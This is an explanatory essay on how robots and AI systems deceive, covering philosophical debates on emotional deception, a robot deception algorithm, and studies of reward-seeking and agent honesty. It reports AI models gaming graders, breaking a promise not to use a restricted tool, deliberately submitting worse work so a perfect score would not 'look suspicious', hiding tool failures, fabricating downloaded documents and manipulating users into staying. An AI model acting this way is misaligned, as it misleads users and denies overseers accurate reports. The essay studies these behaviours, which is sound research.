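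A false belief about the world is likely to end when the person learns the facts, but an emotional response can survive them. Once the man sees the pill in its compartment, he will probably stop believing that he has taken it. Turkle and her colleagues introduced thirty children, aged 5 to 13, to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Cog's main developer then spent about half an hour showing each child how it tracked eyes and copied movements, until it was only a list of instructions on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. Explaining the mechanism didn't break their attachment, though some of them may have been playing along rather than holding a false belief.

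Sætra distinguishes *full deception*, in which a person believes that the robot is a human being or an animal, from *partial deception*, in which they know that it is a machine but can't help reacting as if it were alive. Partial deception about the pill is hard to imagine. The man might have a nagging feeling that he has taken it, but if he knows he hasn't, he can take it.

For people with dementia, even a successful explanation of what a robot is works only temporarily. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies and found that people moved back and forth between knowing that a robot was artificial and treating it as alive. They propose that a robot deceives someone when fast, automatic thinking overrides slow, deliberate thinking, so that the person mistakes what the robot is. This definition works less well for false claims about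 the world. The man with the pillbox could think carefully about the robot's report and still believe it, because he can't find out what is in the box without looking.

Harms from deception about the world are also easier to trace than harms from emotional deception. A skipped dose happens on a particular day, and a doctor can connect it to the false report. The emotional harms that Wang and colleagues list from earlier writing include misplaced trust, grief when a robot breaks, and neglect of human relationships. These build up slowly and have other possible causes, such as the loneliness that led someone to want a robot. Turkle has since extended her concern to chatbots, and the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports her warning that personal chatbot companions can erode people's emotional capacities. Her warning is about a whole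 society over many years, so a four-week study of 14 people can neither confirm nor refute it.

### Danaher's case that feigned feeling is usually not deception

Danaher thinks critics like Turkle are looking for something nobody can find. He defends *ethical behaviourism*, the view that a robot's outward behaviour is enough to determine how people ought to treat it. On this view, if a robot consistently acts as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in responding as if the care were real.

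His first reason is that people are in the same position with each other. Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only judge by what he does. His second reason is that no other evidence should outweigh behaviour. Someone might say that a whimpering dog has real feelings because it is made of living tissue or has a brain. Danaher replies that some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave more or less normally, and nobody dismisses their feelings on that account. If such a person turned out to have no brain tissue at all, he doubts that this alone would justify dismissing their feelings.

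Danaher's claim is about evidence, and it leaves open whether feelings are more than behaviour and whether a robot's display can mislead. Painting eyes on a robot, for example, doesn't show that it can see. To find out, someone would have to check whether it could describe their clothes or follow them with its gaze. Danaher therefore asks whether the robot's behaviour is *complete*, meaning that it includes enough of what normally goes with the feeling or ability, and whether it is *consistent*. If a robot shows affection but does only some of what a friend would do, he counts its affection as incomplete rather than false. A robot that shows affection and then acts against the person's interests may be a false friend.

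The medication robot's "I was worried about you" might meet this standard if the robot also called for help when the man fell and encouraged him to visit his sister. It would fail if the robot sounded worried only in the week before his subscription ran out.

### Objections from Musiał and Sætra

Musiał argues that behaviour alone can't show whether an emotion is genuine, because people can interpret the same behaviour differently. In his example, B shows every usual sign of loving A but doesn't want to marry. A decides that the love isn't genuine and leaves. B then behaves in exactly the same way towards C, who finds the love genuine. Since the behaviour is identical, A and C must be relying on different explanations of it. Musiał concludes that people should look for the best explanation of a robot's behaviour, using all the relevant evidence, including what its designers intended.

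His example shows that two people can interpret the same behaviour differently, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show both interpretations are equally good. The point about designers is more damaging to Danaher. Suppose a leaked design document shows that the medication robot's worried voice comes on whenever a subscription is about to expire. The man would have good reason to doubt the robot's concern as soon as he read the document, even if he hadn't noticed the pattern himself. Smids (2020), in *Danaher’s Ethical Behaviourism*, had already argued that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation. According to Musiał, Danaher later accepted that such inferences have a role and that what goes on inside a robot matters, but still held that behaviour is sufficient evidence of what goes on inside.

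Musiał also reports an objection by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who separates the reasons for believing that someone is a friend from the reasons for valuing their friendship. Someone's behaviour can be a reason to believe they are a friend. But people value a friend partly for what the friend actually thinks and feels, so two companions who behaved identically might not be equally valuable as friends.

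Sætra disputes the distinction between pretending to have a state and hiding one, which matters because Danaher excuses most pretending but treats hiding as a possible betrayal. Sætra argues that a robot that fakes empathy conceals its lack of empathy. As it stands, this argument would count every false signal as hiding, since each conceals the truth it contradicts. Another of his examples works better because a single gesture fakes one state and hides a different one. A robot that holds its chin and seems to ponder a question pretends to need time, and so hides its ability to answer at once.

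Sætra judges deception by its effect on people, so he also thinks Danaher is wrong to focus on the robot. People can react to a robot's sad face whether or not they have good evidence that the robot is sad. Sætra argues that if robots often exploit such signals, the signals become less useful between people too, though he presents this as a question for further research.

### Why the argument does not extend to the pillbox

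Ethical behaviourism is persuasive when behaviour is the best evidence available. In the case of the pill, looking in the box would give better evidence. The robot could give the same answer every time the man asked, show a green tick on its screen and send a matching entry to his clinic while the pill was still in the box.

The man may have been justified in believing the robot, because it had always been right before, but that only means he was not foolish to trust it. People can also have good grounds for believing a skilled liar. Danaher can argue that, for ethical purposes, there is nothing more to find out about a robot's feelings once its behaviour passes the test. But there is clearly more to find out about the pill, and the answer affects the man's blood pressure.

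Other defences of emotional robots fail here for the same reason. Danaher describes Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel's view that a robot's emotional cues are true or false according to how well they help the robot and the person coordinate. But "You've taken today's pill" might help the robot and the man coordinate perfectly, and a soothing answer might be appropriate by Coeckelbergh's standard, even though the man hasn't taken the pill. Anyone defending the false report has to argue that it did some good, while conceding that it was false.

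### Manipulation without deception

*Emotional manipulation* means steering someone by exploiting their feelings. It often involves emotional deception, but a robot or AI system can also exploit feelings by saying something true or asking a question.

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play a user, chat with an app for four exchanges and then say goodbye, for instance with "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In one, the chatbot implies that leaving will hurt it, which is emotional deception if the chatbot can't be hurt. In another, it presses the user to answer a question, which is neither true nor false. In a third, it carries on as though the user had not said goodbye,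 which need not imply any feeling. These tactics can work through the user's real politeness or guilt.

Emotional deception can also occur without manipulation. Pepper's cheerful voice in the retirement villages was meant to make the lessons more pleasant. If it led anyone to think that Pepper enjoyed the Seven Wonders, they were mistaken about the robot, but nobody used the mistake to get them to do anything.

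### Four sentences from a medication robot

A robot might tell a man that he has taken today's pill when it is still in the box. This is deception about the world if the robot's maker set it to overcount doses because clinics like good figures, but only a false account if a sensor failed. Either way, the man may miss his medication, and opening the box would show that the robot was wrong.

Suppose a robot tells a patient who needs his medication, "I'll be so upset if you don't take your pill." The patient does need the pill, but the claim about the robot's feelings is false if the robot can't be upset. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) discuss a very similar line in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*. They place it at the top of a four-level scale, where a machine claims to have a self with emotions. They think it might be permissible only in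 rare cases, such as chemotherapy, and with the patient's prior consent. The line would probably help the patient medically, but he may start taking his pills for the robot's sake and stop when someone takes the robot away.

A robot can use a feigned feeling to make a false fact more believable, as when it tells someone who hasn't had their pill, "It would make me so happy if you trusted me. You've had your pill." Babel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. In one condition it cited the count from its computer vision system. In another it said that using its guess would make it happy, which had significantly more influence. The robot's happiness is no evidence about the number of jelly beans, so people seem to have let a social reason affect a factual judgement. Some may only have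 been humouring the robot, which would matter less when estimating jelly beans than when deciding whether a pill had been taken.

Attachment might have a similar effect over a longer period. In the retirement villages, the people most attached to Pepper also trusted it most, averaging 3.75 on a five-point scale against 2.75 among the least attached. But these averages come from groups of two and five people, and trust may have led to attachment rather than the reverse. If attachment does raise trust, showing the man his pill would correct this morning's falsehood, but he would still be inclined to believe the next one.

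Suppose a robot wakes a man at three in the morning because he took yesterday's pill an hour late, and tells him in a grave voice that missing his pills can cause a stroke. The statement is true, and the robot claims no feeling. Whether this is deception depends on what he comes to believe. If he now thinks that one late pill has put him in immediate danger, the robot has used a true statement to mislead him about the world, which is paltering if the effect serves an ulterior end. If he understands the risk correctly but is frightened, the robot has manipulated him without deceiving him. A nurse could tell which by asking him how dangerous he thinks a late pill is. Accurate figures would help in the first case, but in the second the robot needs to stop waking him up.

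### Where the two kinds overlap

A false statement about the world can do emotional harm. If the man's daughter phoned while he was asleep and the robot tells him that nobody called, he may become lonelier and more dependent on the robot. Carers sometimes use such statements for emotional ends too. Wang and colleagues give the example of a carer who gets someone with dementia to dress by falsely promising a visit from relatives. These cases are a good reason to classify a deception by what it is about rather than by the harm it does. Someone could check the phone's call log and find that the robot's statement was false, however the man felt about it.

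A harder case is a machine that misleads people about their own feelings. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, model an emotional support chatbot that gains whenever a user keeps talking. Before the chatbot says anything, the user thinks there is a probability p that they are in a bad emotional state, and they will keep talking only if that probability reaches a threshold x, which is higher than p. The chatbot knows the user's true state. Its best strategy is always to tell users in a bad state that they are in one, and to tell users in a good state the same thing with probability

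p(1 − x) / ((1 − p)x)

With p = 0.2 and x = 0.5, this comes to 0.25. Out of 100 users, 20 are in a bad state and 80 are fine. The chatbot tells all 20 that they are in a bad state, and it tells 20 of the 80 the same thing. The message has a 50% chance of being true, which is just enough to keep the users who get it talking, so the chatbot keeps 40 users instead of none.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that this deception doesn't make users worse off on average, which is correct if the alternative is a chatbot that gives no information. But under their model's payoffs, users in this example would average 0.5 with an honest chatbot and 0.4 with the deceptive one.

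The user's mood is outside the chatbot, so a false statement about it counts as deception about the world. But users can't check their mood by looking, as they could check a pillbox, and have to rely mainly on their own sense of how they feel. In the model, if users judge their own state correctly with probability α, the chatbot has to multiply its rate of false messages by (1 − α)/α to stay believable to those who feel fine. At 80 per cent accuracy, it can mislead only 5 of the 80 healthy users instead of 20, and at 100 per cent it can't mislead any. As accuracy falls towards 50 per cent, this protection disappears, so the people least sure of how they feel are the easiest to mislead.

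## How do robots and AI systems come to say false things about the world?

A home robot might wrongly tell its owner that the stove is off because someone programmed it to mislead her, because answers like that earned approval during training, or because it misread the burner. Only some of these causes would make the answer deceptive, and the same answer can have more than one cause.

### Robots built to deceive

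Around 2010, Wagner and Arkin's *Acting Deceptively* presented an algorithm that lets a robot decide whether to deceive and then choose a false signal. They described the work as arguably the first detailed examination of robot deception. Their running example is a robot hiding from soldiers who are overrunning a military base. They used a definition from biology, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the sender. This definition doesn't require intention, so it also covers a grasshopper's camouflage.

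The first part of the algorithm decides whether deception is worthwhile. The robot represents an encounter as a table of payoffs, one for each combination of its own action and the other party's, and calculates two numbers from it. *Interdependence* measures how far each side's payoff depends on what the other does. *Correspondence* measures how far their interests agree, and is negative when they conflict. The algorithm recommends deception if interdependence is above 0.66 and correspondence is below −0.33. The robot would gain nothing by misleading the soldiers if their choices made no difference to it, or if both sides benefited from the same outcome.

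Wagner and Arkin tried these conditions on standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, interdependence is 0.8 and correspondence is −0.8, so deception is worthwhile. In a trust game, where both players do best by cooperating, correspondence is 0.2, so deception is not worthwhile. They also list a purely competitive game as warranting deception, although its interdependence of 0.5 is below their threshold. Of 1,000 random encounters, 19.1 per cent met the conditions. Simulated robots that deceived in those cases earned significantly more than robots that never did, even when one deception in five failed.

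The second part of the algorithm chooses the signal. Suppose the robot is hiding in the left of three corridors. A seeker would gain 10 points by searching there and lose 10 by searching either of the others. The robot calculates which false expectations would help it by subtracting points from the left corridor and adding points to the other two. If it adjusts each by 20 points, the target is for the seeker to expect to lose 10 on the left and gain 10 in either of the others. The robot then predicts how each signal it can send, such as tracks, sounds or heat, would change the seeker's expectations, and picks the one that brings them closest to the target. In one worked example, it predicts that placing all three signals on the right would make the seeker 93 per cent likely to search there.

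These predictions depend on knowing what the seeker can perceive. In simulations, hiders escaped 78 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about the seeker's sensors and 95 per cent of the time when they knew about all of them. A seeker with no sensors could not be misled, because it could not receive the false signal. It still missed the hider in about 66 per cent of games, but only because it was choosing among three corridors at random.

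Wagner and Arkin also tested the idea on real robots, using small wheeled machines with webcams as hider and seeker. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers it knocked over. It learned, for example, that when only the red marker had fallen, there was a 94 per cent chance that the robot had gone to the centre. To leave a false trail, it drove towards the centre, knocked over the red marker, and then turned off to the left or right. The seeker had learned roughly what the markers indicated from its own practice runs.

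The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials, which is not much better than chance, since a seeker searching at random would have missed the hider in about 13. The pattern of failures is better evidence that the false trail worked. All 5 failures were among the 7 trials in which the hider knocked over the wrong markers. In the other 13, the trail came out as planned and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A seeker searching at random would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of missing the hider in all 13.

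The false trail meets Danaher's three conditions for deception. The fallen markers were a signal, people normally expect a trail to lead to whoever made it, and the purpose was to stay hidden. If deception also requires an intention, Wagner and Arkin supplied one when they designed the game and its payoffs. A manufacturer that wanted to mislead customers could do so more simply, with a single line of code that makes a stove robot say "off".

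### Training that rewards appearances

Robots can also come to deceive without anyone programming them to. Wagner and Arkin describe a 2007 experiment by Dario Floreano and colleagues, in which robots' signals evolved over generations. When the robots in a colony were genetically different and selection favoured successful individuals over successful colonies, the robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not.

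Human approval can have a similar effect. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was closer to the behaviour they wanted. A program learned to predict people's choices, and training favoured movements that the program scored highly. One simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

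The hand's behaviour misled people about where the ball was, and it persisted because it misled them. This counts as deception under a definition that requires only a goal, but not under one that requires an intention, because nothing suggests that the hand represented the people watching or what they would believe.

AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. Alex Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes it from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. In one of his examples, a model is reward-seeking without reward hacking because it could cheat on a programming test but refrains, since a grader would probably notice (Meinke 2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*).

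A reward-seeking model is hard to identify because it behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how far the two copies' behaviour differed in the direction the grader rewarded. They did not state the grader's preferences in a prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

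Researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much smaller for an earlier version, which broke its promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time respectively.

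The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 87 per cent does not mean that the documents made the model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded.

Breaking a promise also differs from giving a false account of the world. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's post about the study, describes a test closer to the stove robot's report. In this test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

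Newer models show signs of the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which describes a model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is a strong case of deception even under a definition that requires intention, because the model's stated reason for submitting worse work was to avoid suspicion.

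Not every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Researchers are still working out why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Diverse training may be one such pressure. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and reasoning about reward that is very rare at first can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

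The stove robot shows why variety might have this effect. If it trained only on evening stove checks, it could do well by learning to say "off". If it trained on a hundred household jobs, it would need a different trick for each, whereas working out what the grader can see and making that look right would help with all of them. A robot that learned to do this might also give false reports about jobs it had never done in training. This could explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differed, but only a comparison of their training would show whether it does.

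### Deception by word and action in a game

Sometimes a model deceives because its task calls for it. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MineAmongUs, a version of the game *Among Us* set in Minecraft's three-dimensional world. The players were *vision-language models*, which process images as well as text. In each game, two of the eight players were imposters, who tried to kill the others without being seen. The other six were crewmates, who completed small jobs called missions. When a player reported a body or pressed an emergency button, everyone met to talk and vote on whom to eject.

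Players could talk only in meetings, so at other times an imposter had to mislead the others through its actions. It might stand at a mission site and pretend to work, then tell the next meeting that it had been there when the victim died. Two of the researchers read the logs of 48 games and identified 23 forms of deception. They then had GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B play 192 games, and used Qwen3.6-27B to label the deceptions. It found 2,194 faked missions, 692 invented alibis and 369 false eyewitness reports.

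Some models playing imposters received worked examples of deceptive tactics, while others received only the rules and their role. The difference in their win rates was not statistically significant.

The false statements may not have helped the imposters much either. Invented alibis (−0.02) and faked missions (−0.07) had almost no correlation with winning. The strongest correlations were for killing when nobody was watching (0.43) and running away afterwards (0.41), which is unsurprising because imposters win by killing crewmates. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they label deception may just be good play. Faked missions looked more important in their comparison of six other models, where the three best imposters faked missions 6.6 times as often as the three worst, but six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

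When the imposters could use only their first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games and won only once, when time ran out. There were no meetings, so they had no opportunity to lie. Crewmates with the same restriction also struggled to find their way around and complete missions. In all the other experiments, the researchers therefore gave every player, along with the images, a written record of where the others were or had last been seen.

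*AI Deception* lists perception, planning and the ability to carry out a plan as things a system needs to deceive. These models were too weak at perception to deceive by sight alone, which limits the results. However, a household robot connected to cameras and door sensors throughout a home might have the kind of help that the researchers provided.

The imposters' alibis count as deception under any definition that requires only a goal, because they were false and served the goal of avoiding ejection. But the rules of the game supplied that goal, and the other players had reason to expect lies. The study therefore shows that these models can deceive through words and actions, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so while helping someone around the house.

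### Mistaking what is there

Poor perception can prevent a robot from deceiving anyone, but it can also cause the robot to say false things by mistake. If a robot mistakes a vitamin tablet for a blood-pressure pill, it may wrongly report that a man has taken his medicine. The report matches what the robot's system represents as true, and nobody gains from the mistake.

The models in MineAmongUs are particularly weak at keeping track of where things are, and Ahn and colleagues attribute the collapse of first-person play to this weakness. Play also broke down when the researchers supplied the full record of positions but removed the images, so written information could not replace sight. A household robot with the same weakness could turn away from the stove, lose track of which burner it had seen lit, and report the wrong one.

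A vision system can also learn to look for the wrong thing. Højmark and colleagues cite a program for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease. Similarly, if every lit burner in a stove robot's training pictures had a pot on it, the robot might learn to look for pots and then report that a bare lit burner was off.

Better reasoning may not correct an error of perception, because the mistake happens before the reasoning begins. Suppose a pot hides most of a small blue flame, and the robot's vision system does not register the part that shows. The robot may reason carefully about the knobs, the time of day and its owner's habits, but none of that will make its vision system detect the flame. Moving the camera to the other side of the pot probably would.

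*AI Deception* separates such errors from deception. It describes *hallucination*, the production of content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material, as a lack of ability, and says the system gains nothing from the listener's response. It recommends better data and better models for hallucination, and adversarial tests and outside oversight for deception. The distinction works well for the misread pill and the hidden flame, but less well for guesses, because a system can guess out of ignorance and also to earn a reward.

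### Guessing

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible burner temperature even without a reading. Whether it gives a temperature anyway or says it doesn't know depends partly on how its training scores admissions of ignorance.

Suppose the stove robot has not looked at the stove, which is off on 95 per cent of evenings. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, saying "off" earns 0.95 points on average. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance.

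A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points and the guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is better than nothing only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 9 points, the robot should guess only if it is more than 90 per cent sure, so it would still say "off". With a penalty of 99 points, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure, so "I haven't checked" would be the better answer. If the designer penalises a missed fire no more than a wrong answer in a quiz, the robot will probably guess.

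The guess would be right on 19 evenings out of 20, which might make the robot seem reliable. The owner would still be wrong to think it had looked. If the robot guesses because guesses earn points, its answer also serves a purpose other than informing her.

### When the words and the body disagree

A robot that perceives and reasons well can still give a false account of what it has done. In many designs, one part of the system handles language and another controls the motors. If the language part has no direct access to what happened, it has to rely on the commands it sent or on a short message from the controller.

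Suppose an owner asks her robot to turn off the stove. The language module sends the controller a command to turn the second knob. The gripper closes on the knob but slips, so the arm completes its turn without moving the knob. The controller reports that the movement is complete, which is true of the arm. The language module then tells the owner, "I turned the stove off." This statement is false because nothing in the system checked the burner, even though neither part misreported its own work.

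Wagner and Arkin's hider did not always leave the trail it planned. In two trials it tried to knock over the red marker and missed. In others it accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away where it was. If someone had asked it which trail it had left, and it had answered from its plan, it would have been honestly mistaken about its failed attempt to deceive in 7 of the 20 trials.

Software agents can also fail to finish what they intended to do. Players in MineAmongUs acted by writing short programs, which could contain several steps and which the game stopped if they took too long. Imposters also wrote private notes about the purpose of many of these actions. Someone who mistook such a note for a record of events could conclude that a player had reached a room when its program had stopped in the corridor.

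The robot could avoid the false report by looking at the burner after turning the knob and reporting what it sees. If its maker didn't foresee that the gripper would slip, the false report is an error. If the maker knew about the problem and left out the check to make the robot seem quicker, the report may be deception.

Training can turn this accidental error into a habit. The robot might sometimes check the burner and sometimes just report what it had planned to do. People who see only the reports would rate both kinds the same, but skipping the check saves time, so the robot would complete more jobs and earn more reward. Over time, it would learn to say "I turned the stove off" without checking.

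## How often do current AI systems give users a false account?

In recent tests, AI models gave false accounts in anywhere from none to nearly all of their tasks. The rate varies between models, but depends at least as much on what the system was reporting, what had gone wrong, and whether the researchers gave it a reason to hide the problem. Researchers find false accounts by comparing answers about voting with the official rules, a reported reading with what a tool returned, and a claim of finished work with the system's own record.

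### Facts about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on common voter questions. About 14 per cent of the answers given in October on voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, were wrong or outdated (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

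Some of the errors would not have affected a vote, but 5.9 per cent of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's story. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

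Anthropic told NPR that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI disputed some of the findings. It announced on 20 October, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT now included voting information that Democracy Works compiles with election officials, so some of the October answers may predate that change.

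The sample was large. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gives a total of 151,872 answers about 63 races, and also reports significant gaps between answers in English and in Spanish. The harder problem is deciding what to count as an error, and other election tests have drawn the line elsewhere:

- Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.
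- Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.
- For the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist.

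An answer that leaves out a district is unhelpful but not false, so the 48 per cent can't be compared with the nonprofit's 14 per cent. Voting rules are also an unusually hard subject because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, they differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next.

How well people would do without a chatbot also matters. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

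Schaul and Duncan found that chatbots often made errors by citing websites with incorrect information, some of which seemed to be written by AI. These errors don't look like deception, because nothing suggests that the chatbots gain from repeating false information.

### Values that a tool never returned

Researchers can check an agent more precisely when it has to look something up, because they control what the lookup returns. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin result. The people and accounts were fictional, so the model could get each value only from a software tool, which always failed.

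An honest model would report the failure. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value without any warning, or if it declined for an invented reason, such as claiming to have no access to balances when its tool existed to fetch them. Their main results cover the 688 requests for information that the tool was supposed to hold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to 14.1 per cent of these, but the rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

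| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

When the status is "error", the model only has to pass that on, but when the status is "OK", it has to recognize that the contents are useless. In this experiment, it was also instructed to base its answer on whatever the tool returned. A stove robot might therefore admit that it can't tell whether a burner is on if its sensor reports an error, but invent a temperature if the sensor reports success and returns a blank reading.

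The model's instructions also included no approved way for it to report a failed lookup. When Sethi and colleagues made it write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, dishonest responses fell from 14.1 to 0.87 per cent. The model could apparently recognise most of the silent failures once it had to look for them. The researchers examined nine commercial or open-source agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. With the standard instructions from one of them, CrewAI, 24.7 per cent of responses were dishonest.

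The study counts two different kinds of response as fabrication. In the first, the model invents a value, such as a balance of $4,182.30, which is fabrication in the ordinary sense. In the second, the model repeats what the tool returned, such as a balance of "#Zx!!", which is unlikely to fool a customer. The high rates for corrupted and redacted values may include many responses of the second kind.

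Most of the results come from a single model that newer ones have replaced. Three other models showed the same pattern in a smaller comparison, and the smaller models had higher rates. A related Gemini model classified the responses, and the researchers checked its labels against a human's on only 30 examples.

### When an error message is not enough

Other experiments show that a clear error message does not guarantee an honest report. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not properly complete. The title compares the agents to employees who hide bad news from their bosses. In many of the tasks, the agent's tools were broken and returned error messages, but the agents often kept quiet about them:

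- **Unreadable file.** The agent had to answer a question from a file that it could not open. On average, models gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5 per cent of cases, from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2.
- **Irrelevant file.** The file opened but did not contain the necessary information. Models failed to mention this in 76.4 per cent of cases.
- **Decoy.** The requested file was unreadable, but a readable one with a similar name was in the same folder. Models used the decoy without saying so in 53.6 per cent of cases.
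- **Missing download tool.** The agent had to download a document but had no tool for doing so. Models did not report the failed download in 72.1 per cent of cases.
- **Nonexistent document.** The agent had to download a document that did not exist. Models failed to report this in 60.7 per cent of cases, and in 45 per cent they wrote a fake document and saved it as if they had downloaded it.

GPT-5 scored zero on the last task because it always disclosed the problem. It still often created a file, but labelled the contents as synthetic.

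These rates are much higher than those Sethi and colleagues found, perhaps because many of the tasks required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left no room for an honest answer like "I couldn't open the file". Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models that had done badly. The rate for one, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, fell from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent. Telling the three models not to guess and to report any problems also helped, but between 25 and 50 per cent of their answers still hid the failure.

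Guo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, but newer models still misreport outcomes. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested in DECEPEVAL also received explicit error messages. Without any inducement to deceive, they still misreported the outcome in 2.2 to 23.75 per cent of tool-use tasks.

DECEPEVAL's 1,532 pairs of neutral and induced tasks cover tool use, coding and *long-horizon* work, in which new facts arrive during the task and the agent has to correct what it said earlier. With an inducement, the nine models deceived in an average of 37 per cent of coding tasks, 51 per cent of tool-use tasks and 87 per cent of long-horizon tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that coding has the lowest rate because anyone can check whether a program works by running it. Grok 4.5 had the largest increase, with its deception rate on long-horizon tasks rising from 3.1 per cent in the neutral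 versions to 99.6 per cent in the induced ones.

Adding more inducements did not always increase deception. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7 per cent of tool-use tasks that offered a reward. When the tasks also included a threat, a conflicting goal and a gap in oversight, the rate fell to 19.3 per cent, and the model refused more than twice as often. A model may behave more cautiously when a task is obviously contrived than when it offers an ordinary-looking incentive.

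*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday errands in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. Each of its 477 tasks put the agent under pressure, for example through a damaged file, a limit on searches or an order from someone in authority. Across nine models, the rate of deceptive reports ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 1.7 per cent, excluding the about 15 per cent of its runs that produced no clear verdict.

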